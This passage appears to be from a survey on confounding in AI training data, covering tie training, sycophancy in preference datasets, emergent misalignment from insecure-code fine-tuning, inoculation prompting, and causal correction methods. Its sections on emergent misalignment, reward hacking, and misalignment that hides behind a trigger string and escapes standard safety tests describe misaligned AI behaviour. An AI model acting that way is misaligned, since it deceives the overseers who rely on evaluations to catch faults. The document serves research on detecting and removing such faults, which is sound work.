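Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest inferring aims from background information, such as demographics or earlier conversations. This takes none of the rater's time, but as with guessed expertise, even a few wrong guesses would leave some of the confounding in place. Background is probably a better guide to expertise than to aims, which can change from one conversation to the next.

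### Adding ties

A company can also teach the reward model to ignore features that shouldn't affect the reward, by adding pairs of equally good answers and picking each winner at random (see the section on balanced collection). Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) introduced this method, called *tie training*, in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They analysed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and proved under simplifying assumptions that DPO relies on misleading features even with unlimited data.

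Random labels may seem to contain no information, but they do not cancel out. If m is the difference between the model's scores for the tied answers, the average loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

which is lowest at m = 0. Suppose the model scores the longer of two equally good answers higher by 2, so that it expects this answer to win 88% of the time. When the longer answer wins, training increases the difference with a strength of 0.12. When it loses, training reduces the difference with a strength of 0.88. Over many ties the model stops rewarding length.

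In one experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters chose between hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, while features like street number and lobby size were irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data. After ordinary training, the model's accuracy was 92% on similar data and 64% when the correlation was reversed. Adding 30% ties, or pairs of equally good hotels, raised accuracy under reversal to 87% if the tied hotels differed a lot in irrelevant features, and to 77% if they differed little. In a small neural network, accuracy under reversal stayed at about 25% as the ordinary training data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. These tasks were synthetic, and the researchers knew exactly which options were equally good.

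Ties can correct for some of the traces that a hidden factor leaves in a text. In the earlier jargon example, experts and novices would both rate a detailed answer with jargon and a detailed answer without it as equally good. With enough of these ties, the reward model's scores of 0.78 and 0.42 would approach 0.60, and the company would not need to know who was an expert.

We can't determine the value of detail itself from ties, because detailed and plain answers are tied only on average, and few individual raters would report a tie.

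Ties also depend on whoever judges that two answers are equally good. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, an online post about this research, a commenter considered a developer who can judge answers only by how good they look after careful inspection. The reply was that ties can't take a model beyond that standard, but would make it rely less on what looks good at a glance.

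Randomly labelled ties also do not remove the bias in the original comparisons. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels its added pairs in one direction, so that their bias cancels the existing bias. This cancels the average difference in style between winners and losers, but style can still gain weight through its correlation with factual content. The cancellation can also fail, for instance when different question formats have their own styles, and random labels are safer in that case.

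Developers can also use ties to test a model. In their work on selecting ties, Moya and colleagues set some aside and measured the average of m² over them. A model that ignores irrelevant features would score zero. Developers can calculate this average without listing those features, but it only covers the ones that differ between the tied answers.

### Confounding and disagreement

Preference data can mislead even without confounding, because raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), as described by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, call the unrecorded reason for such disagreement *hidden context*. They showed that a reward model that averages over hidden context ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

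Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The company assigns all pairs at random and equally often. A beats a randomly chosen alternative 60% of the time, B does so 70% of the time, and C 20%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the data didn't include C, the model would rank A first.

Confounding and disagreement can also occur together. In the example with technical questions, random assignment would lower the detailed answer's win rate from 62% to 50% by removing the confounding. Experts would still choose the detailed answer in 70% of pairs and novices in 30%, so the company would have to give each group its own scores or decide openly how much weight to give each group's preferences.

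### Does preference data teach models to flatter?

Chatbots often agree with users who are wrong, which is called *sycophancy*. A common explanation is that this comes from the preference data. The user's opinion influences both the claim in the prompt and the choice between an answer that agrees and one that objects. If people generally prefer agreement, models will learn to agree.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets to see whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, HH-RLHF has choices by crowdworkers who judged answers as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment has choices by people in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, on a scale from 0 to 6, and whether the user's claim was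 valid. On a first set of 299 examples, its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of most human judges 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
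| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the most common result was that both answers agreed to the same degree. Much of the preference is also for agreeing with valid claims, which is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

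The exception in Chatbot Arena is large and fits the confounding account, since these voters judge answers to their own messages. Agreement was also more popular when users signalled that they did not want to be contradicted. But the datasets differ in prompts, raters and instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

Appropriate agreement can also cause problems. Suppose 80% of users' claims are right, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 70% of comparisons about right claims and 40% of comparisons about wrong ones. Agreement then wins 64% of the time overall. A model that can't tell whether a claim is right will learn to agree with everyone, because the claim's validity is a hidden factor. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on any of these labels.

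They recommend using more representative raters. They also recommend auditing and reweighting the data by the validity of the claims, their content, and how open users are to disagreement. Forcing agreeing answers to win exactly half of all comparisons would be simpler, but it would also remove justified preferences, as balancing length against raters' choices would.

Replacing human raters with a language model does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness, and trained small chatbots using automated judges whose instructions emphasised those values. These chatbots agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the instructions played down the same values. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

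The study also found that putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average across 14 models. Someone else's profile made little difference. The company could use recorded expertise to decide how much detail each user gets, but a chatbot that is given the whole profile may be more likely to tell that user what they want to hear.

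### Corrections inside the model

Other researchers change the reward model instead of the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold. A second network is trained to predict the raters' preferences from the non-causal part, while the reward model is trained to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must also be able to reconstruct the original representation, which prevents the model from discarding difficult information.

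Yang and colleagues report that their method produced more accurate reward models and better chatbots in mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and sycophantic wording. The method is attractive because nobody has to name the misleading features in advance, whereas the adversarial model in the HH-RLHF case study requires a record of each rater's aim.

Without such a record, however, the method can use only the comparisons. It removes everything that predicts preferences from the non-causal part, whether raters care about the feature or it merely accompanies something they care about. The limit on information may exclude weak cues. But when software sends most answers with jargon to experts, jargon strongly predicts approval, so the model is likely to keep it in the causal part.

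## How does the assembly of fine-tuning data confound language models, and what removes it?

Developers can confound a language model's training data when they assemble it for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into an assistant. They usually combine many datasets, each written for one purpose, such as teaching the model to write code, refuse dangerous requests, or disagree with users who are wrong. The purpose determines the behaviour in the examples. It also affects the form of the prompts, because prompts written for the same dataset tend to share a vocabulary and layout. The model never receives the purpose, so the purpose is a hidden factor, with the form of the prompt as X and the behaviour as Y.

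### Rules that nobody meant to teach

Murray, Qi and colleagues studied this in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), using the model Tülu 3. Ai2, the research institute that made Tülu 3, has published all of the model's fine-tuning data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes answers elaborately worded requests with code, even when they have nothing to do with programming.

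The identity from the chatbot example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 90% of responses in the coding dataset contain code, compared with 10% elsewhere, and that the word itself makes no difference. Then

P(code | "elucidate") = 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78

If the coding dataset made up a tenth of all the data and "elucidate" were equally common everywhere, the figure would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The rest of the prompt usually shows whether the user wants code, so the model could learn a better rule, as with the cow in the field, but nothing in the data forces it to ignore "elucidate".

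Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to find such behaviour. It needs only the ability to send prompts to a model, and it searches in four steps:

1. Collect short descriptions of prompts from an existing dataset, such as "restricts the answer to yes or no".
2. Choose up to five descriptions at random, and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them.
3. Send the prompt to the model under test, and have another model score how clearly the response shows the unwanted behaviour.
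4. Keep the prompts with the highest scores, and choose their descriptions more often in the next round.

Murray and colleagues used SURF on Tülu 3 and six commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 mini. When SURF searched for cases where a model wrongly contradicts the user, 9% of its final prompts produced this failure in Opus 4.5, 52% in Haiku 4.5 and 85% in Tülu 3. The search keeps the worst prompts it finds, so these figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use. But when the researchers reworded the prompts and repeated each one 100 times, most of the searches still had failure rates in the tens of percent, so the failures were not one-off accidents.

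Haiku 4.5, for example, answered no in all 20 trials when asked "Is 2+5=7?", but never when asked "2+5=7?". Anthropic does not publish its training data, so outsiders can't trace the cause. They can for Tülu 3, whose training data is public. A second tool, TURF, identifies what is wrong with a bad response, finds the 1,000 training responses with the most similar descriptions, and counts which kinds of prompt they came with. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 came with prompts in formal, elaborate language.

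The clearest causal evidence comes from questions about inventions. Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge users' assumptions. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses deny the claim. The finished model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained new models with fewer of the 250 examples, the models rejected fewer true claims. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts also made the models reject true claims less often, so a pattern can depend on more than one part of the data.

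Such patterns can also distort benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2, hardly changed. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share the same fine-tuning examples, and all learned the three patterns that the researchers measured across sizes, so increasing model size does not solve the problem.

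### The curator's intent as a confounder

The purpose of a dataset can affect more than its format. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as confounding. The examples came from a language model with instructions to hide subtle vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would. The curator's intent, C, therefore determined both the task, T, and the persona in which the model performs it, S:

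T ← C → S

Every example contains both, so the data does not show that someone could write insecure code without being malicious. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the model's response to any prompt x as an average over the personas p that it might adopt:

P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

This has the same form as the identity from the chatbot example. Before fine-tuning, P(p | x) depends on the situation, so a teacher persona is likely for a child's question and an engineer persona for a security question. Fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more likely for every prompt, including those unrelated to code.

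The main evidence for this account is a control experiment by Betley and colleagues. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for an educational purpose. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone cannot explain the effect.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also propose a way to remove the persona, called GRASP, which works without anyone naming it. The persona pushes the model's weights in the same direction in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. Ordinary fine-tuning should therefore change the weights most along the persona's direction. GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the direction of largest change in each adapted layer, described by two unit vectors u and v. It then discards this model and trains again from the start, removing that direction from every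 gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

Anything the original model already represented along this direction stays in place. The method only prevents fine-tuning from adding to it.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that the error in finding the persona's direction is at most about 2m / (s√r), plus sampling noise, where s is the strength of the persona's push, m is the strength of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the persona's push is twice as strong as the task's and the task has 25 directions, the bound is 0.2. If the task is simple or the persona is weak, the largest change may come from the task, so the developer should inspect the direction before removing it.

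In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, ordinary fine-tuning led to misaligned answers in 59.1% of cases, and GRASP reduced this to zero. Most of those misaligned answers were incoherent, and with incoherent answers excluded, GRASP reduced the rate from 4.0% to zero. With GRASP, the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of coding tests, compared with 93.9% after ordinary training. The misalignment test used only eight questions, with 100 answers to each, so it could have missed misalignment that appears only in particular situations.

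GRASP also helped when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions was 0.34 before fine-tuning, 0.47 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 with GRASP. The financial advice scored 0.99 on a five-point scale with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning, both below the original model's 1.69. The researchers had already classified each post's political lean, so they could have trained on the neutral posts alone, but they did not compare GRASP with this simpler remedy.

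### Stating the hidden factor in the prompt

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) interpret the educational control differently. They think the educational request works because it explains the insecure code, so the model has less reason to change its behaviour in general. They turned this idea into a method. During training, the developer records the hidden factor in the prompt by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. The developer then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

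In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to answer in English when the instruction was absent, but still often used capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three other datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code, greatly reduced the misalignment. The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so a developer who also wants to prevent that needs a different prompt.

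A simplified calculation shows why the instruction may reduce learning. Suppose a model answers in Spanish with probability p and otherwise in English. Training on a Spanish answer raises the score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 1% without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction reduces this factor from 0.99 to 0.05. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found results that fit this explanation. Across four settings, the method reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of wanted abilities, and prompts worked better if they elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training.

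The wording matters because these datasets lack overlap. If every example has the same instruction, the model cannot learn from the data whether the trait depends on it, so it has to rely on what it already associates with the words. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string did not protect against misalignment from insecure code. Neither did an instruction that resembled the effective one but didn't mention errors in the code.

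A meaningless label can work when the data also includes contrasting examples without it. To imitate an attack, Tan and colleagues put an unusual string into the prompts of 6,000 insecure examples and left it out of 6,000 secure ones. The model became misaligned when the string was present and stayed aligned otherwise. The string served as a source label of the kind that Kirk and Krueger proposed. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained without labels used Spanish about 60% of the time, but a model trained with an instruction to speak Spanish on only the Spanish half reliably answered in French when the instruction was absent. Both tests had only two sources, so they do not show how well labels would work for dozens of datasets.

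The best figure for inoculation in realistic training is second-hand. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), inoculation reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production training. Reward hacking is when a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The study used reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples, so the inoculation instruction can also lead the model to try the unwanted strategy more often.

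### Misalignment that remains behind a trigger

An inoculated model can still show the trait when something in the prompt resembles the training instruction. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about code security could bring out broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code, even though the prompt did not ask for misaligned behavior. Models trained with the educational requests behaved similarly. This supports the view that the educational context made the misalignment conditional, and counts against the idea that those models had learned a harmless teacher's persona.

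Riché and colleagues found that prompts could trigger the trait by negating the inoculation instruction, copying its structure or sharing its keywords. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Prompts were more likely to trigger the behaviour if they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

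A developer might try to make the trigger harder to activate by adding a password to the instruction. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the correct password brought out more of the unwanted trait than any alternative tested, but the trait could still appear when the password or the instruction was missing. Under an ordinary system prompt, models trained with a password showed somewhat less of the trait than models trained without one.

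Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of additional weights. They trained the adapter to produce only the unwanted trait, kept it fixed during the rest of training, and then discarded it. Its basic version produced fewer and much weaker triggers than the instruction did. Adapters also worked where an instruction cannot, for example when a safety-trained model refuses to write hate speech even if told to. Across nine setups, the three versions of the adapter offered the best average trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. But the confidence intervals were wide, and stronger suppression usually weakened the wanted trait somewhat.

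### Training on the tasks of deployment

If misalignment depends on context, a developer needs safety training in the contexts where people will use the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless conversations can make a misaligned model look aligned in standard tests. When a trigger was present, however, such models were as broadly misaligned as models without that fine-tuning. This pattern fits the earlier case in which safety training on chat prompts did not carry over to agent tasks, where a model takes actions instead of just answering.

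The obvious remedy is to add agent tasks to the safety training, but the experiments in this section do not measure how much this helps compared with training on chat alone. The added tasks would also have to cover those that occur in deployment, because safety training on tasks with a code editor might not carry over to tasks with a bank account.

Training on the right kind of task doesn't always remove the confounding either. One of Tülu 3's maths datasets often has formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and 65% of its responses use a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Tülu 3 can't run this library, so it sometimes invents the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths problems without changing their meaning, use of the library rose by 50% and accuracy fell. This happened even after reinforcement learning that rewarded Tülu 3 for correct answers to maths problems.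 For other patterns, later training sometimes weakened and sometimes strengthened the link.

Deployment context can also suppress a failure. Adding earlier conversation turns before a question about an invention made Tülu 3 less likely to reject true claims, even when those turns were examples of rejections. The Claude models failed much less often with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them. A test with bare prompts can therefore find failures that few app users would see, and still miss misalignment that appears only in an agent task.

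### Crossing formats with behaviours

Tülu 3 mishandles invention questions because all of those in its training data have a false premise. The developer can add questions in the same format with true premises and ordinary answers. With 250 of each, only half the questions in that format call for rejection, so the model has to use information about the invention to tell them apart. Murray and colleagues found that adding such examples made models reject fewer true claims. The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, which is the behaviour the dataset was meant to teach.

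The same effect appears with a harmless phrase. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", because 93% of such problems in its data end that way. Adding two-part problems without the phrase made the model use it less, and a model trained on data without the phrase never used it.

Diluting the data with unrelated good examples does not cross the factors. A million extra cooking questions would make invention questions a smaller share of the data, but P(reject | invention question) would still be 1. *Conditional misalignment* similarly reports that mixing harmful data with benign data can make misalignment disappear from standard tests while it still appears when a trigger is present. To prevent this, the benign examples would need to share the context of the harmful ones.

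Once the developer knows which format to cross, crossing takes only a few hundred examples, a tiny part of Tülu 3's 940,000. But some combinations make no sense, such as a harmless answer that provides a requested bomb recipe. The evidence also covers only two patterns, and Murray and colleagues did not repeat the full reinforcement learning stage after changing the data.

### Consistency training

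A developer might hope to get the benefit of crossing without writing new examples by using *consistency training*, which trains the model to respond the same way however a prompt is worded. One version takes the model's answer to a neutral prompt and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt contains a biasing cue. Another trains the model's internal activations to match across the two prompts. Other versions generate several answers or revise a draft, and train on the result.

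Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on models deliberately given one of four faults. One fault was reliance on a spurious correlation. To create it, they fine-tuned models on restaurant reviews in which a mention of "ambiance" was correlated with scores of 3 or 4, and they reversed this correlation in the test. The table shows how often consistency training reduced each fault, and the average change in percentage points for the two methods that use pairs of prompts.

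| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Change when matching answers | Change when matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training reduced the spurious correlation as often as it increased it across 173 runs. The two versions that use pairs changed it in opposite directions, and neither change was statistically significant.

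The sycophancy result also involves confounded data. Africa and Mani induced sycophancy by training a model on maths questions in which the user proposed an answer and the model confirmed it. The user was always right in training, so the format predicted agreement, but in the test the user was wrong. This is the reverse of the invention questions. Consistency training usually made the sycophancy worse. Its labels come from the model itself, so they can repeat the model's mistake, whereas crossed examples would include users who are wrong.

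Africa and Mani think that consistency training strengthens faults that are already stable across prompts and weakens erratic ones. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base models but hardly at all in models that were already instruction-tuned. Earlier studies had better results with sycophancy, probably because they started with models that usually answered the neutral prompts honestly.

### Finding patterns that nobody suspects

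All of these remedies work better if the developer knows what to look for. SURF needs a description of the unwanted behaviour, and TURF needs a bad response. *UNMASK* starts from the training data instead. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as small programs, such as one that checks whether a sentence contains "never". The system keeps only the patterns that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data. It then edits each pattern out of some examples and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

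The last step matters because a model may not use every pattern in the data. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, UNMASK found ten patterns. The classifier BERT relied on nine, but the stronger RoBERTa on only six. The patterns can also define groups for rebalancing. On a dataset of online comments, retraining BERT's final layer on balanced groups raised its accuracy at recognising toxic comments in the worst group from 59% to 72%, compared with 70% in an earlier study that used groups labelled by hand.

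UNMASK also found patterns in preference data for reward models, including links between the preferred answer and its length or formatting. In questions about safety, the strongest link was between the preferred answer and an apologetic refusal. The developer may want this link, because a refusal is often the right answer to a dangerous request. The test did not include a reward model, so it does not show whether one would rely on these patterns.

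The system can find only what a short program can check, such as a word, a length or a list. It would detect that coding prompts often contain "elucidate", but it would miss a malicious intent shared by thousands of differently worded examples, because no such feature marks it. The paper lists topic, style and other hidden shortcuts among the things the system misses.

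## How should one choose among the remedies and combine them?

After finding a misleading pattern, a developer can narrow the choice of remedy with six questions, starting with the questions that require no new data.

1. Will the link between inputs and the hidden factor change in deployment? If it will stay the same and the model only makes forecasts, the developer should leave the data alone. If the system itself will choose the inputs, as a chatbot does when it decides how much detail to give, the link will almost certainly change.
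2. Can the developer name the hidden factor? If not, recording it and setting quotas for it are impossible, which leaves random assignment and deployment data.
3. Can the developer record it accurately? Wrong labels leave some of the confounding in place unless the developer can correct for them.
4. Does every relevant kind of input occur with every value of the factor? If so, adjusting or reweighting the existing data may be enough, though the effective sample size can be small. If a combination is missing, the developer has to collect it.
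5. Can the developer decide who gets which input? If so, assigning even a small part of the data at random is worthwhile, because it also deals with factors nobody has named.
6. Can the developer sample deployment safely? This requires correct labels, tolerable mistakes and conditions that last long enough for the data to be useful.

If the records are unusable and the developer can neither assign inputs nor sample them from deployment, none of the remedies applies. The developer should then limit the model's use to conditions like those it was trained in.

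Developers often can't be sure of the answer to the first question. Suppose the company with the chatbot doesn't know whether it will face deployment A or C, and half of the answers in each are detailed. Training on balanced ratings adds 0.018 to the lowest possible mean squared error in either deployment. Training on the original ratings adds nothing in A but 0.065 in C. Balancing therefore gives a lower expected error if the probability of C is above about 28%.

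| Remedy | Requires | Costs | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the hidden factor | A known factor, accurate records, overlap | Raters' time, some privacy | Changes in how inputs and the recorded factor occur together | Unrecorded factors |
| Deployment-matched data | A pilot or running system, correct labels | New labels whenever conditions change | All hidden factors, in that deployment | Other deployments, and the effect of changing the inputs |
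| Balancing by quota | A factor known during collection | Slower collection | Confounding by that factor | All other factors |
| Random assignment | Control over who gets which input | Raters may judge inputs they know little about | Confounding by any factor | A different mix of people in deployment |

### A classifier for a new hospital

Suppose a developer has trained a classifier to detect cancer in images of tissue from four hospitals and wants to use it in a fifth. The hospital is a hidden factor because hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue and in how many of their patients have cancer. The developer can identify this factor and record it perfectly, but no training image comes from the fifth hospital, so the developer can't estimate P(y | x, z) for that hospital from the records.

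The records are still useful for balancing. If cancer is equally common in the images from all four hospitals, the look of a hospital's slides no longer helps to predict it. A laboratory could also scan the same slides on several scanners, so that each tissue sample appears with every scanner, though still with only its original staining.

Corrections without new labels have had limited success. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues tested 20 large models for tissue images and found none fully robust to differences between medical centres. Even together, standardising the stain colours and correcting the models' internal representations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres. Unlabelled images from a new hospital may not help much either. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that methods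 that only make the training inputs resemble the deployment inputs often align features like background and colour instead of the relevant ones. On its benchmarks, some existing methods did worse than ordinary training.

The developer can sample this deployment safely because the classifier can run in the background while pathologists diagnose patients as usual. Unlike a choice of insulin dose, its predictions don't affect the outcome, so the pathologists' diagnoses can serve as labels. If one slide in 20 shows cancer, 1,000 slides will contain about 50 cancers. If the classifier finds 90% of them, the standard error of that figure is about four percentage points. The developer should therefore balance the old data, then use labelled slides from the new hospital to test the model and, if necessary, retrain it.

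### An assistant with a new kind of task

Suppose the company now wants its chatbot to pay invoices as well as answer questions. When the old ratings were collected, the chatbot usually answered casual questions without asking for confirmation, and users liked that because a mistake would have done them little harm. The harm a mistake could do is the hidden factor, since it influenced both how the chatbot behaved and what users approved of. Paying an invoice without asking for confirmation can be an expensive mistake.

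The company may think of this factor, but it can't be confident that there are no others. Better records of the old conversations would not help, because none of them involved payments. But the company controls the inputs, so it can write test invoices, have the chatbot handle each one both with and without asking for confirmation, and assign the results at random to raters who know what a mistake would cost.

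Because live payments are too risky at first, the company could begin with simulated accounts and then move to small real payments that a person approves before they go out. The simulation matches deployment only if its invoices contain the errors and frauds that occur in practice, so the company should replace simulated cases with real ones as the pilot grows.

Ordinary tests may not reveal that a model will do poorly on a new task. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes reward models that judged answers about images but learned shortcuts that used only the text. The shortcuts worked well on test data similar to the training data and poorly elsewhere. The paper's correction raised average accuracy in six unfamiliar settings from 68.1% to 78.5%. Questions about images have little in common with payments, but a reward model for text could fail in the same way.

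### Correcting a large dataset with a small randomised one

The company will probably have many more old ratings than randomly assigned ones. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, proposed a way to use both. Let τ(x) be the true effect of a treatment on people with characteristics x, and let ω(x) be the difference between treated and untreated people in the confounded data. The method estimates the correction

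η(x) = τ(x) − ω(x)

in four steps:

1. Estimate ω(x) from the large confounded dataset, using any suitable method.
2. Multiply each outcome in the randomised sample by 1/e if the person got the treatment and by −1/(1 − e) if not, where e is the probability of getting it. The average of these numbers is the true effect.
3. Subtract the estimate of ω(x) from each number, and fit a linear function θᵀx to the differences.
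4. Add this function to the estimate of ω(x).

In the chatbot example, the treatment is a detailed answer and e is one half. Approval of a detailed answer counts as 2, approval of a plain one as −2, and disapproval as 0. The average is ½ × 0.60 × 2 − ½ × 0.60 × 2 = 0. Subtracting the old estimate of 0.24 gives a correction of −0.24, and adding this to the old estimate gives 0.

So far the old ratings have contributed nothing, because the 0.24 cancels out. They become useful when the effect of detail varies in a complicated way and the confounding does not. Suppose the effect differs across 100 topics, but the software adds the same false gap of 0.24 in each. The company has 100,000 old ratings and 1,000 randomised ones, both spread evenly over the topics. If it used only the ten randomised ratings for a topic, the standard error of that topic's estimated effect would be about 0.3. With the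 correction, it would be about 0.06, because all 1,000 randomised ratings help to estimate the one shared gap.

The randomised sample doesn't have to cover everyone in the large dataset. In a simulation, Kallus and colleagues limited it to the middle third of the range of x, and their method still estimated the effect reasonably well over the full range. This worked because the true correction was linear. They point out that assuming a linear correction is weaker than assuming no hidden confounding, which would mean a correction of zero.

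The method also assumes that people with the same x respond to the treatment in the same way in both datasets. Suppose experts make up a fifth of the people who gave the old ratings but half of the raters in the randomised sample, and x does not include expertise. The method would then estimate the effect of detail as zero, although it is −0.12 in the population the company cares about.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on data from the Tennessee STAR experiment, which began in 1985 and randomly assigned pupils to small classes (13 to 17 pupils) or regular ones (22 to 25). They used the test scores of 4,218 pupils at the end of first grade. Their randomised sample contained between 10% and 50% of the 2,811 pupils at rural or inner-city schools. To create the confounded dataset, they combined the remaining pupils from these schools with all those from urban and suburban schools, then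 removed the higher-scoring half of the pupils in small classes, which made small classes look less effective than they were. They also hid the type of school from every method.

Their method, combined with either of two standard regression methods, predicted the effect of small classes more accurately than using either dataset alone. The test's pupils and scores are realistic, but its bias is not, because in real schools nobody removes pupils according to their results. Hiding the type of school may have made the test harder, since pupils at different types of school may respond differently to small classes.

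Later research shows that the form of the correction matters a great deal. In *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) proved that an experiment can reveal bias in estimates from confounded data, but cannot confirm that the bias lies within given limits unless one assumes that it varies smoothly. Otherwise, the bias could have a spike so narrow that the experiment would almost certainly miss it. For example, if one rating in 10,000 concerns a topic for which the software works differently, a random sample of 1,000 ratings has a 90% chance of containing none on that topic. Fawkes and colleagues replaced the linear function with a smooth one of no fixed shape and calculated intervals for the true effect. These intervals, too, are reliable only if the bias varies as smoothly as assumed.

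Other methods relax different requirements. *A Partial Initialization Strategy to Mitigate the Overfitting Problem in CATE Estimation* (2025) trains a neural network on the confounded data, then adjusts it with the randomised data in a way meant to prevent overfitting to the small sample. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (2025) uses a randomised sample that contains only outcomes, and tests this on STAR and two other trials with samples of 50 to 128 people.

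### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

A small balanced dataset can also correct a neural network that has already learned from confounded data. The last layer of a classifier combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a prediction. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced the last layer with one trained on data with equal numbers of examples from each combination of label and misleading feature.

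| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type (Waterbirds) | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between sentences (MultiNLI) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they fall when the network stops using a correlation that holds in that data. On worst-group accuracy, the method did about as well as GroupDRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

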